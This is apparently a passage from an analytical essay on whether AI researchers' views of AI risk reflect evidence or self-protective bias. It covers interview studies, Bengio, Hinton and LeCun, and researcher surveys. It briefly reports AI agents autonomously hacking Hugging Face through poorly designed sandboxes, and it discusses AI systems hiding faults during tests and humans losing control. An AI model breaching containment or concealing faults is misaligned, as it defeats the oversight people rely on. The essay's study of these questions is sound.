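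The question sounds like an attempt to put an outsider in their place, but one commenter checked the point and agreed that the amount was enormous. Others disputed the objection. One argued that a few words of instruction are enough to keep such a model to a single character. Another expected developers to make their systems more coherent because incoherence limits what the systems can do. The objection was substantive, even if rude, because strangers could test it and partly refute it.

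The same researcher said that a question about AI was "more of a sociological question than it is a technical question", because the programs people call AI have changed so much in 50 years. This could be an evasion or a good reason not to make a forecast.

### Who accepted the arguments

If researchers dismiss AI risk to protect their profession, those with the most to lose should be the most dismissive. The results weakly suggest the opposite. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) reports that researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has written. They also tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). University and company researchers accepted the arguments at similar rates, although those in companies presumably had more money at stake.

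This is weak evidence. Shermohammed calculated correlations for hundreds of pairs of variables without adjusting for their number, so a few would look strong by chance alone. Half of the interviewees had an h-index of 8 or less, so even most of the better-cited ones were not famous. The comparison counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which reputation alone makes people resist, but it can't show how leading researchers would react.

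Researchers who had heard of AI alignment were somewhat more likely to call the argument for it valid. But 30 of those who had never heard of it, just over half, also called the argument valid, so people evidently did not need years of exposure to find it reasonable.

### How far people moved

Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no, and 12 gave ambiguous answers. The true proportion is probably below 41%, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated. If everyone who wasn't asked would have said no, it would be 25%, which is still a lot for a conversation of less than an hour.

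Some of the shifts appear in the transcripts, which are better evidence than the interviewees' own reports. Thirty people said that advanced AI would never exist, and nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates checked four of these nine, and in all four the person had said "never" first. But four of the nine estimates were more than 200 years, which is close to "never". Gates sometimes pressed for a number, for example by asking the neuroscientist whether they meant a hundred years or a thousand.

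In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, leaving out the 11 who had already agreed to share their transcripts, and 82 replied. People who had reported changing their minds in the interview were much more likely to say that it had a lasting effect (a correlation of 0.49), which makes it less likely that they were just being polite at the time.

However, the follow-up asked only whether the effect had lasted, not which way beliefs had moved. Someone who had become more sceptical after thinking it over could truthfully answer yes. The people who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it. They may have accepted it later, or found the discussion memorable without being persuaded.

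Among interviewees who answered both questions, about a third were interested in alignment research or already doing it, whether or not they had called the alignment argument valid. Those who declined said they had other skills and priorities, wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, or weren't at the forefront of such work. Nearly all of the 13 who were potentially interested wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. None of the 13 later reported taking a new action at work. The 12 interviewees who did report one had either said no to alignment research or given no answer about it.

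These reasons are practical, and most people in any field would give similar ones for not changing speciality. They also suggest that a researcher's inaction is weak evidence of what they believe, because a person can accept that a danger is real and carry on with the same research, as several physicists did at Los Alamos.

### Unfamiliarity or defensiveness?

A substantial minority of these researchers changed their opinion, which fits unfamiliarity with the argument better than strong defensiveness. Someone with a firm motive to reject the argument should have found fault with it and kept their opinion. A weaker motive is harder to rule out, because the hypothesis is only that self-protection is part of the explanation. A mild bias would make people change their opinions less without preventing change altogether, and the study had no comparison group to show how much unbiased people would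 have changed theirs.

An audience member at the June talk came close to raising this hypothesis. They pointed out that AI researchers have large incentives, including money and press attention, to exaggerate AI's strengths and play down its weaknesses, and asked whether Gates had adjusted for this. Gates had not, and was surprised by how many interviewees thought that advanced AI would never arrive or were pessimistic about AI. Researchers who wanted to promote their field would probably not say that its most ambitious goal was impossible, although saying so would also give them a reason to dismiss the risk.

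The friendly setting may have weakened any defensiveness. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compared the interviews to therapy and suspected that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects openness separately from the strength of the arguments. Gates opened by asking about the researchers' own work and what excited them. An hour of respectful attention might have had an effect like Steele's self-affirmation, even though it concerned the same work that the argument threatened. If so, some interviewees shifted their views because they had no need to defend themselves. An experimenter could test this by having half of a group of researchers write a self-affirming essay before reading the argument.

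Politeness may also have inflated the results. Gates, who had paid the interviewees, also asked them whether the interview had affected them. When the neuroscientist said they had enjoyed it, Gates mentioned hearing this often and wondering, "are you lying?"

The transcripts could still support a stronger test. They record the reasons each researcher gave for doubt before ChatGPT existed. Some of those reasons concerned the limits of GPT-3 or the pace of progress in early 2022, and both have changed a great deal. Gates's team could interview the same people again to see whether those whose stated reasons no longer hold now think differently about the risk, without relying on anyone's memory of their earlier opinion.

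Gates and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, also ran a small test of how convincing researchers found different introductions to AI safety. Researchers preferred texts aimed at a machine learning audience, usually written by other machine learning researchers. This could reflect distrust of outsiders, since the same case may sound more credible from a colleague. It could equally reflect content, because colleagues write about technical problems that readers recognise from their own work, while philosophers write about hypothetical machines. The test can't separate these explanations because the author and the style changed together. Giving researchers the same text under two different authors' names would isolate the effect of the author's identity.

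## Three founders of deep learning who disagree: Bengio, Hinton and LeCun

Most of the researchers Gates interviewed were young and had little past work to defend, but Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have decades of it. They worked on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, when most of the field had lost interest. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a Google executive, LeCun recalls that they set out around 2010 to revive the subject under a new name, deep learning. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for this work, and nearly every AI system that now worries people depends on it.

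Bengio and Hinton now warn of catastrophe from AI, while LeCun is not worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). If attachment to past work makes researchers dismiss AI risk, it should affect all three, so it does not by itself explain their disagreement.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio told the BBC that AI risk is emotionally hard for people who have built a career and an identity around doing something good for society. In a May 2023 headline, the BBC reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he had never said so. He gave his own account that August in an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

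Bengio began his research in 1986 and for most of his career thought of it as pure science. His programs were so much less capable than people that he didn't think about how anyone might misuse them. When companies began using deep learning in the 2010s, he thought more about its effects on society, mainly the good ones. He worked on drug discovery and climate change, and he and colleagues in the social sciences began discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration of 2018, a statement of principles for responsible AI.

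Around 2019 Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument about losing control of advanced AI, but says he "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still thought AI research was good on balance and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He kept feeling good about his work while, in his words, "somehow looking the other way".

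Bengio had respectable reasons for not working on AI safety at the time. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the programs in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous. He also expected advanced AI to be so different from current systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

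Bengio also writes that it never occurred to him to ask whether some code should be kept from the public. But researchers argued about that question for months after OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019. Either the dispute made little impression on him or he now remembers himself as more naive than he was.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned visibly better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the scale of the training. He had argued in his papers that such systems lacked the ingredients for deliberate reasoning, and had spent more than two years on a method that might supply them. If scale was already supplying some of those ingredients and his method might supply the rest, human-level AI could be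 near. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4, read more about safety, and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

He turns to psychology only after this. Accepting the conclusion meant questioning the value of his work and his sense of his own worth. He writes that most people want to see themselves as "fundamentally good", and that it is human nature to brush painful thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. This is the version of the defensiveness hypothesis in which people protect their self-image, and he believes he did so himself.

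Bengio had dismissed the danger because he thought it was distant, so the shorter timeline is enough to explain why he changed his mind, as one would expect of someone reasoning from evidence. Self-image could explain only the delay between reading Russell and early 2023. Even that delay could have been sensible, because a person can accept Russell's argument and do nothing about it if they believe it won't matter for a century. But Bengio doesn't describe it that way. He calls himself "short-sighted", and his phrase about looking the other way describes avoidance. His first search for ChatGPT's failures is also ambiguous. He may have been looking for faults in unwelcome evidence, but researchers routinely test new systems by trying to break them.

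Bengio asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty, and expects that biases still affect his own thinking. He names one possible source, a 20-month-old grandchild who is "very present" in his thoughts. Under Heather Douglas's rule for scientists' values, love for a grandchild is a good reason to demand strong evidence of safety but no reason to think the danger is more likely. Bengio also has a professional stake, because since 2025 he has led LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI and would have less reason to exist if the danger were small.

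### Hinton's resignation

Hinton left his part-time job at Google in early May 2023, aged 75. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. His view of AI had changed before he resigned, although newspapers treated the resignation as the moment he turned against it. In March, while still at Google, he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity (Smithsonian Magazine, *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*).

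Hinton's stated reason was much like Bengio's. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, according to Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought such machines were very close. He had also long believed that computer models were weaker than the brain but no longer did, as he explained at a conference that MIT Sloan reported on.

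Bengio's essay gives the argument that Hinton made in a talk at Cambridge that May. Computers calculate exactly, and identical copies of a program can share what they learn far faster than people can. Speech carries about 39 bits a second. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, or 24 billion bits at 16 bits each. A person would need almost 20 years of non-stop talking to transmit that much, while a fast link between computers would take a few seconds. The comparison is rough, because a list of parameters is not the same as the knowledge it encodes, but anyone can check and dispute it. The argument supports the claim that machines could surpass people once they match them. It doesn't show that they would have harmful goals, so Hinton's worry also needs the rest of the risk argument.

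The *New York Times* suggested that Hinton had left Google in order to criticise it, and he corrected this on Twitter the same day. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect the company. He also thought Google had behaved responsibly, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. He had believed in the danger and even mentioned it while he worked there, but he felt less free to discuss it. Other company researchers may be in the same position, so their public calm is poor evidence of what they think.

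Hinton told the *Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as quoted in The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*. He was probably right, since several groups were working on neural networks, including Bengio's and LeCun's, and somebody would have made the same advances eventually. But that argument would remove much of the credit along with the blame, and people rarely apply it to credit. Hinton at least admitted that he was using an excuse to console himself. Like the physicists after Hiroshima, he was trying to feel less responsible for a danger he fully accepted was real.

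When people used to ask Hinton why he worked on a dangerous technology, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" problems. In that answer he accepted that the danger existed and gave curiosity as his motive. So he was never a clear case of the dismissal that the defensiveness hypothesis describes, though for decades he thought the danger was too remote to interrupt his work.

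Hinton's regret hurt his self-image somewhat, but it was also flattering, since a more dangerous invention implies a more important inventor. Von Neumann joked that Oppenheimer professed guilt to claim credit for the sin, and the joke would apply equally to Hinton. The regret did not hurt his reputation, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

### What LeCun argues

LeCun's case against the danger consists of several claims, which he has developed in lectures and interviews over many years.

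1. **Language models cannot reach human-level intelligence.** A language model chooses each word from a finite list, so it can give every candidate a probability. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, because there are too many. LeCun argues that an intelligent system has to learn a simplified description of the world that leaves out whatever it cannot predict, as astronomers did when they put the sun at the centre and the planets' odd movements made sense. He calls the result a world model. Given the present state of the world and an action, it predicts the next state. A system with a world model can plan by choosing a target state and searching for the actions that lead there. A pure language model, in his view, does no such search.
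2. **Progress will be slow and public.** LeCun thinks several conceptual breakthroughs are still missing. He also thinks that the whole scientific community will have to contribute to them, and dismisses the idea of a small team building human-level AI in secret.
3. **Engineers can give machines safe objectives.** In the design he calls objective-driven AI, a system can act only by finding a plan that satisfies its goals, and engineers build in further objectives, or guardrails, that every plan must respect.
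4. **Control will improve by trial and error.** He has compared AI to the jet engine, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of refinement.
5. **People will stay in charge.** LeCun has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. He expects them to resemble a staff of research assistants who may be cleverer than the scientist directing them, and says "we will still be their boss".

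These are substantive objections. The first two concern how and when advanced AI will arrive, and someone could accept both and still expect a disaster later. LeCun himself wants to build a system that would model the world, take a goal and search for actions that achieve it. The argument from instrumental convergence is about almost exactly this kind of system. If he succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer be a reason for reassurance, and his optimism will depend on the last three claims.

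Those claims are harder to support. Guardrails work if their designers state them correctly and completely, and Wiener's bottle factory and Gates's boat race both went wrong because somebody stated a goal badly. Refinement made jet engines safe because people could examine each failure and build a better engine. It would work less well if a system hid its faults during tests, or if the first serious failure was permanent. LeCun would presumably reply that machines will reach the level of simple animals long before they reach ours, leaving plenty of time for small failures. So the fourth claim depends on the second, and fast progress would weaken both.

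He acknowledges a weakness in his comparison with research assistants, since doctoral students are supposed to become independent eventually. He says AI systems will differ because people use them as tools, but the dispute is about whether a very capable system would keep behaving as one.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face. This counts against the first claim, because it is hard to describe the hack as the work of systems that cannot plan at all. LeCun could answer that such agents are no longer pure language models. He accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which he regards as a primitive kind of search. In that case, his claim about pure language models may be true but have little to do with the products companies are building.

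LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incident itself. He told Forlini that the agents were doing what people had asked, and that OpenAI had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. He may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the break-in. But if agents can break into another company while doing exactly what people asked, the incident illustrates Wiener's warning about machines that follow their instructions too well, and LeCun does not answer that warning.

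### What LeCun says about the other side

LeCun also attacks the people who disagree with him. He called fears of extinction "preposterously ridiculous" in a BBC interview quoted by People Matters. In the Fortune interview he called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", and effective altruism "super toxic". He said many people in AI safety have an agenda, and pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to a founder of Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), he told an audience in Paris two weeks earlier that the warnings were partly a way for people to wrap themselves in ethics, and spoke of an enormous superiority complex.

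These remarks are about the speakers and don't address their arguments, so they count as defensive replies. One also comes close to the threat to reputation. LeCun said that when Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman tell people AI could kill everyone, they frighten the public and damage the industry, and he called it the worst marketing campaign imaginable. But he offered this as a reason for executives to stop saying it, not as evidence that they are wrong. His contempt also comes alongside real arguments, sometimes in the same interview, so it shows that he is hostile to the movement but not why he rejected its conclusions.

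### LeCun's employers

When LeCun worked at Meta, critics could easily explain his views by his salary, and Bengio came close to doing so. Taylor Owen, a podcast host who interviewed Bengio at the time, reports that Bengio was concerned that executives like LeCun might be playing down the risk and overstating how well industry could contain it. Bengio also told Owen that he and LeCun agreed the danger was possible and differed mainly over its timing and containment. That now sounds too generous, given what LeCun has said since.

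LeCun's time at Meta fits this theory poorly. He joined in 2013 and founded its research laboratory, and he kept saying that language models could not lead to human-level intelligence while the company spent enormous sums on them. When he left at the end of 2025, he complained about its management and admitted that the published test results for its Llama 4 model had been misleading, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He does not seem to have been adjusting his technical opinions to please his employer. But Meta had a strong interest in resisting regulation, and he mostly agreed with the company about that.

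LeCun's view of extinction did not visibly change after he left Meta, and he still had a financial stake in AI. Smith (2025) reports that he was soon in talks that would value his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, at about $3.5 billion before its launch. In June 2026 he was warning of a "big bubble explosion" at the leading AI companies while raising $1 billion for his own (Constantin 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). AMI Labs builds world models, so his old argument that language models are a dead end is now also a sales pitch for the company. He also worries that large companies will shape regulation to keep out new competitors (El Destape, *Está delirando*), and he now runs one of those competitors.

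LeCun's argument about language models is older than the company, so it cannot have started as a sales pitch. A clean test of whether money influences his views would require him to have no financial stake in AI, but he still works in the field.

### Jobs, evidence or temperament

| | Bengio | Hinton | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reason for calm | Human-level AI was decades to centuries away | It was 30 to 50 years away or more | Current methods lack planning and world models, and people will keep control |
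| After ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Shortened his estimate and became alarmed | Shortened his estimate and became alarmed | Kept his reasons and his conclusion |
| Job and view | Kept his university post as his view changed | Changed his view, then resigned | Changed jobs and kept his view |
| Financial stake in 2026 | Leads a safety nonprofit | Retired from Google | Chairs a company building an alternative to language models |

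None of the three changed his view of the danger after changing jobs, which counts against the simplest funding explanation, that researchers believe whatever suits their employer. Self-image is harder to rule out, because people can keep a belief after leaving the job that first made it convenient, especially if they have defended it in public for years. LeCun would have to take back a great deal if he changed his mind now.

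But self-image cannot explain the disagreement by itself, since all three had staked their careers on the same technology. Bengio had published the same kind of objection as LeCun, that neural networks lacked deliberate reasoning. When GPT-4 appeared, Bengio decided that the objection was failing, whereas LeCun decided that it still held. On Kunda's account, people keep a conclusion they want for as long as they can justify it, so perhaps LeCun had the more durable justification. It rests on a theory of why prediction works for text and fails for video, which better chatbots do not disprove. He would have the same justification if he were reasoning without any bias.

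LeCun may also feel less threatened. He had spent at least a decade trying to get machines to learn from video, and he says text never particularly interested him. If language models turn out to be dangerous, he can regard them as an approach he argued against. Bengio's laboratory, by contrast, developed the attention mechanism those models depend on.

Evidence changed the views of Bengio and Hinton, but LeCun had access to the same evidence, so something else determined how much weight each of them gave it. It may have been temperament. All three spent years defending neural networks against most of their field and turned out to be right, which teaches a person to distrust consensus. LeCun now rejects the industry's faith in language models, while Bengio and Hinton rejected their colleagues' calm about the risk. This explanation is a guess, and it would fit almost any opinion they might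 have ended up with. Testing it would require measuring, for example, how readily each of them had given up other scientific positions before 2022.

### How well people know their own motives

Bengio's essay is the most direct testimony about motive in this debate, so its value depends on how well people can observe their own reasons. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can do this well. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), passers-by at a shop chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of the 52 mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked.

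Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for their reasons, they often give a plausible theory of what usually causes such a choice instead of looking inward. The theory may be right, but an outsider could have supplied it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggested that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general circumstances. They expected reports to get worse with time, as people forget what influenced them and fill in the gap.

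In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had chosen to do so tended to shift towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A researcher's sincere statement that he has always held a view is therefore weak evidence that he did, unless an old interview or paper confirms it. There is such a record for LeCun's objections to language models, which he made publicly while at Meta.

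In the other experiment, students watched a teacher with a European accent who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked him and rated his accent as irritating. They insisted that the accent had lowered their opinion of him, but their dislike of him had made the accent seem irritating. Similarly, LeCun may believe that he dislikes effective altruists because their arguments are bad, when he partly thinks their arguments are bad because he dislikes them. The same could be true of a safety advocate who can't stand Meta.

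By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, Bengio's confession is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who knew he had spent more than thirty years on neural networks could have guessed that self-image kept him from acting on Russell's argument. He was also writing about four years after reading Russell's draft, and he had probably absorbed the common idea that people avoid painful truths. Confessing to a past bias is fairly comfortable too, because it implies that the person has overcome it. His report of what he believed, that human-level AI was decades or centuries off, deserves more trust than his explanation for not acting. Nisbett and Wilson likewise granted that people know their own opinions and plans far better than the processes that produced them.

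Later researchers have found more self-knowledge than Nisbett and Wilson did. Morris and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), asked people how they had chosen between options such as homes to rent. The participants' reports were more accurate than observers' guesses, although the observers also did well. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical objection that the stocking study tested whether people knew the psychological causes of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. This may defend introspection in general, but it does not help much here, because the defensiveness hypothesis is about the causes of a belief. Choosing a home to rent also takes minutes and involves a few known features, whereas an opinion about AI forms over years of reading, conversation and career decisions.

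LeCun's certainty and Hinton's account of a sudden switch also deserve no extra weight for sounding definite. *People confabulate with high confidence* reports an experiment in which a brain-computer interface sometimes showed volunteers a choice they had not made. When the internal evidence for their original choice was weak, they accepted the false one as their own with high confidence.

### Why three cases cannot settle it

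If each of the three had an independent 50% chance of becoming alarmed, for reasons unrelated to protecting their profession, they would still have split two against one, in either direction, 75% of the time. LeCun also differs from the other two in dozens of ways that could explain why he in particular stayed calm, including his nationality, his research on video and his friendships.

Bengio's and Hinton's changes of mind are also not independent. Bengio relied on Hinton's argument about digital hardware to explain why human-level machines would soon become superhuman, and both men had seen the same two products within the same few months. A researcher who had never met either of them but changed their mind for the same reasons would add more evidence to Bengio's than Hinton does.

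Their fame also makes them unusual. Hinton could resign at 75, and Bengio could tell the press that his field was on a dangerous course without fearing for his laboratory. People with secure reputations risk little whether they warn about AI or dismiss the danger. A doctoral student whose supervisor thinks the subject is silly, or an engineer whose visa depends on her employer, has more to lose by agreeing with Bengio, and journalists seldom ask for their views.

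## What surveys show about who worries

Surveys cover thousands of researchers less famous than Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, and allow comparisons by employer, gender or familiarity with the arguments. They also estimate how many researchers dismiss AI risk, which is the group the defensiveness hypothesis has to explain. These estimates vary a great deal depending on who is surveyed and what they are asked.

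### Four rounds by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, whose funding made some researchers suspicious, has surveyed the field four times under Katja Grace. She writes in the group's *FAQ* (2025) that the paper on the 2016 survey was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017. Each time, AI Impacts emailed people who had published at leading AI conferences and asked how likely AI was to end in disaster and when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

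| Round | Respondents | Conferences and journals sampled | Year by which machine intelligence is as likely as not | Median chance of extinction or something as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 10% |

In the 2016 survey, respondents estimated the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. In later rounds, AI Impacts also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

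AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the mean answer to the general question was 18.3%, above the median of 10%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads the lower quartile off a chart of the results as 1%. So about a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 1% or less, and their dismissal is what needs explaining. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is fair, since the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 25%.

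The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 overstates how much opinion changed. People answer such questions in round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and few say anything in between. If 51% of people say 10% or more, the median is 10%, but if 49% do, it could easily be 5%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 round gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. Opinion probably moved towards concern, but by less than a factor of two.

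The 2023 round also shows that respondents don't hold these estimates firmly. The median was 5% among those asked generally about extinction caused by AI, and 10% among those asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is one kind of the first, so it can't be more likely. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each version went to different people, but naming a mechanism seems to have made extinction easier to imagine. The forecasts of machine intelligence have the same weakness. In 2024, respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2042, while others asked when every occupation could be automated gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

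If researchers' disagreement about AI risk is reasoned, those who doubted AI's abilities should change their views when those abilities appear. Forecasts of timing did change between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, when ChatGPT came out, and the expected date for machine intelligence became 12 years earlier. The median risk stayed at 5%, but that doesn't necessarily mean researchers were holding on to a comfortable conclusion. The general risk question set no deadline, so a person could expect machine intelligence sooner without thinking it any more likely to kill everyone. The two rounds also drew on different conferences, which may have affected both results.

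### Three per cent and ten per cent

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey of people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. The team identified 165,226 such people and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished, and the analysis includes 4,260 of those. More than three-quarters worked in universities or research organisations.

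One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse through error or unsuitable application | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
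| Nothing | 1.4% |

This 3% and the 10% from AI Impacts measure different things, so neither refutes the other. AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of extinction, while UCL asked them to name their greatest worry. Suppose every researcher gave extinction a 10% chance and was certain that criminals would use AI for fraud. All of them might name fraud as their greatest worry, so 0% would name extinction even though the median probability was 10%. If instead 3% of researchers thought extinction certain and everyone else thought it impossible, 3% would name it and the median would be zero.

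Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also ranked other dangers higher. In the 2024 round, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of a powerful AI with badly set goals. So the two samples agree on the order of their worries, even though they produced opposite headlines about extinction.

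O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology. The figure is too weak to support those claims. Fears of losing control also appeared under "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "disempowerment" and "safety". Together with existential risk, these categories come to at most 12%, since answers could fall into several categories. "Malicious use", the largest category, could also include an engineered pandemic, which would be a catastrophe by any definition.

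It is still odd to give extinction a one-in-ten chance and worry more about deepfakes. Rabi made a similar objection to Fermi's ten per cent in 1939. Perhaps people write 10% when they mean that they don't know but can't rule it out. Perhaps they worry about harms they already see, or expect somebody else to deal with the worst case. Or perhaps they accept the number but avoid dwelling on it, as Bengio says he did after reading Russell. Only that last explanation is defensive, and we can't identify it from either survey, because nobody asked the same people how likely they thought extinction was, which risk worried them most, and why any mismatch arose.

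### The people who did not answer

AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitation to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Non-response matters only if the people who didn't reply think differently from those who did, and a short calculation shows how much it could matter.

1. Of the 1,489 people who answered the question about extinction, 51% gave at least a 10% chance. That is about 760 people.
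2. If everybody else on the list would have given less than 10%, the true share is 760 out of 19,874, or about 4%.
3. If everybody else would have given 10% or more, only about 730 people on the whole list fall below the line, and the true share is about 96%.
4. If the others were half as likely as the respondents to give at least 10%, then 25.5% of the remaining 18,385 would do so, which is about 4,690 people. Adding the 760 makes 5,450, or 27% of the list.

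Without any assumptions, the replies give a range from 4% to 96%. The range would narrow slightly if AI Impacts could remove the ineligible addresses from the list as well as from the replies. If the same proportion of both were ineligible, the list would shrink to about 15,300 and the range would be 5% to 95%.

The survey results depend partly on how much the researchers who didn't respond differ from those who did. People who find talk of extinction silly may delete an email from AI Impacts, which would inflate the share of respondents who are worried. Worried researchers may be no more likely to respond, since some of them think the time for surveys has passed. In 2023 AI Impacts compared response rates across groups and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This suggests that the respondents had similar backgrounds to the researchers contacted, but it is weaker evidence that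 they held similar views, because a mailing list doesn't show who is worried. It would help to compare the views of people who answered at once with those of people who answered only after the last reminder, since late respondents are often more like people who never respond.

Nonresponse is a larger problem for the UCL survey, which got no answer to more than nine in ten of its invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. Their recruitment was also biased towards people who publish, as AI Impacts' was. AI Impacts thinks staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented in its 2024 sample, because those companies have been publishing less at the conferences it draws on. Interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025 reached some of the people the mailing lists miss.

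### Do the questions take the danger for granted?

Thomas Dietterich, who had rallied colleagues against the *Nature* journal, objected in the Scientific American article that many questions in the 2023 round came from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually be built, which many researchers doubt.

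His point about assumptions is correct and limits what some of the answers mean. A researcher might think there is a 40% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do. Asked to assume the machines exist, she should answer 10%, but her overall estimate of disaster by that route is 4%. A headline that reports the 10% without the assumption more than doubles her estimate. But the question that produced the 2024 median asked about "future AI advances" in general, so it needed no such assumption.

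Dietterich's broader complaint, that asking about extinction suggests extinction, is harder to assess. Grace answered in the same article that it is worth knowing whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. In a later FAQ defending the method more generally, she argues that misunderstandings have made the survey look less robust than it is, and concedes that her terse write-up of the 2022 round may be partly to blame. The replies give her some support, because respondents were free to answer zero and a quarter of them in 2024 answered 1% or less. A suggestive question may still push a person from 1% to 5%, and the difference between the two versions in 2023 is evidence that wording can have roughly that effect.

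O'Donovan and colleagues raise a different objection, that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters with special access to the future, when the more interesting facts are how unsure they are and how much they differ. Asking for a probability does force people to turn a vague feeling into a number. But UCL's open question also assumes something, that the respondent is worried, and only 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them. Before they began, AI Impacts thought existential risk deserved more attention and UCL's group thought it already got too much, and each chose a question that suited its view.

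### Other samples

Julian Michael and colleagues, who have less of a stake in this argument than some others who run such surveys, questioned 480 people in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, in May and June 2022. About 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Most did not agree that such a catastrophe was even plausible, which makes this one of the more dismissive results on record. The survey took place half a year before ChatGPT was released.

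Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their combined views of AI's risks and benefits, and compared them with members of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the result.

| Attitude | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (sees high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
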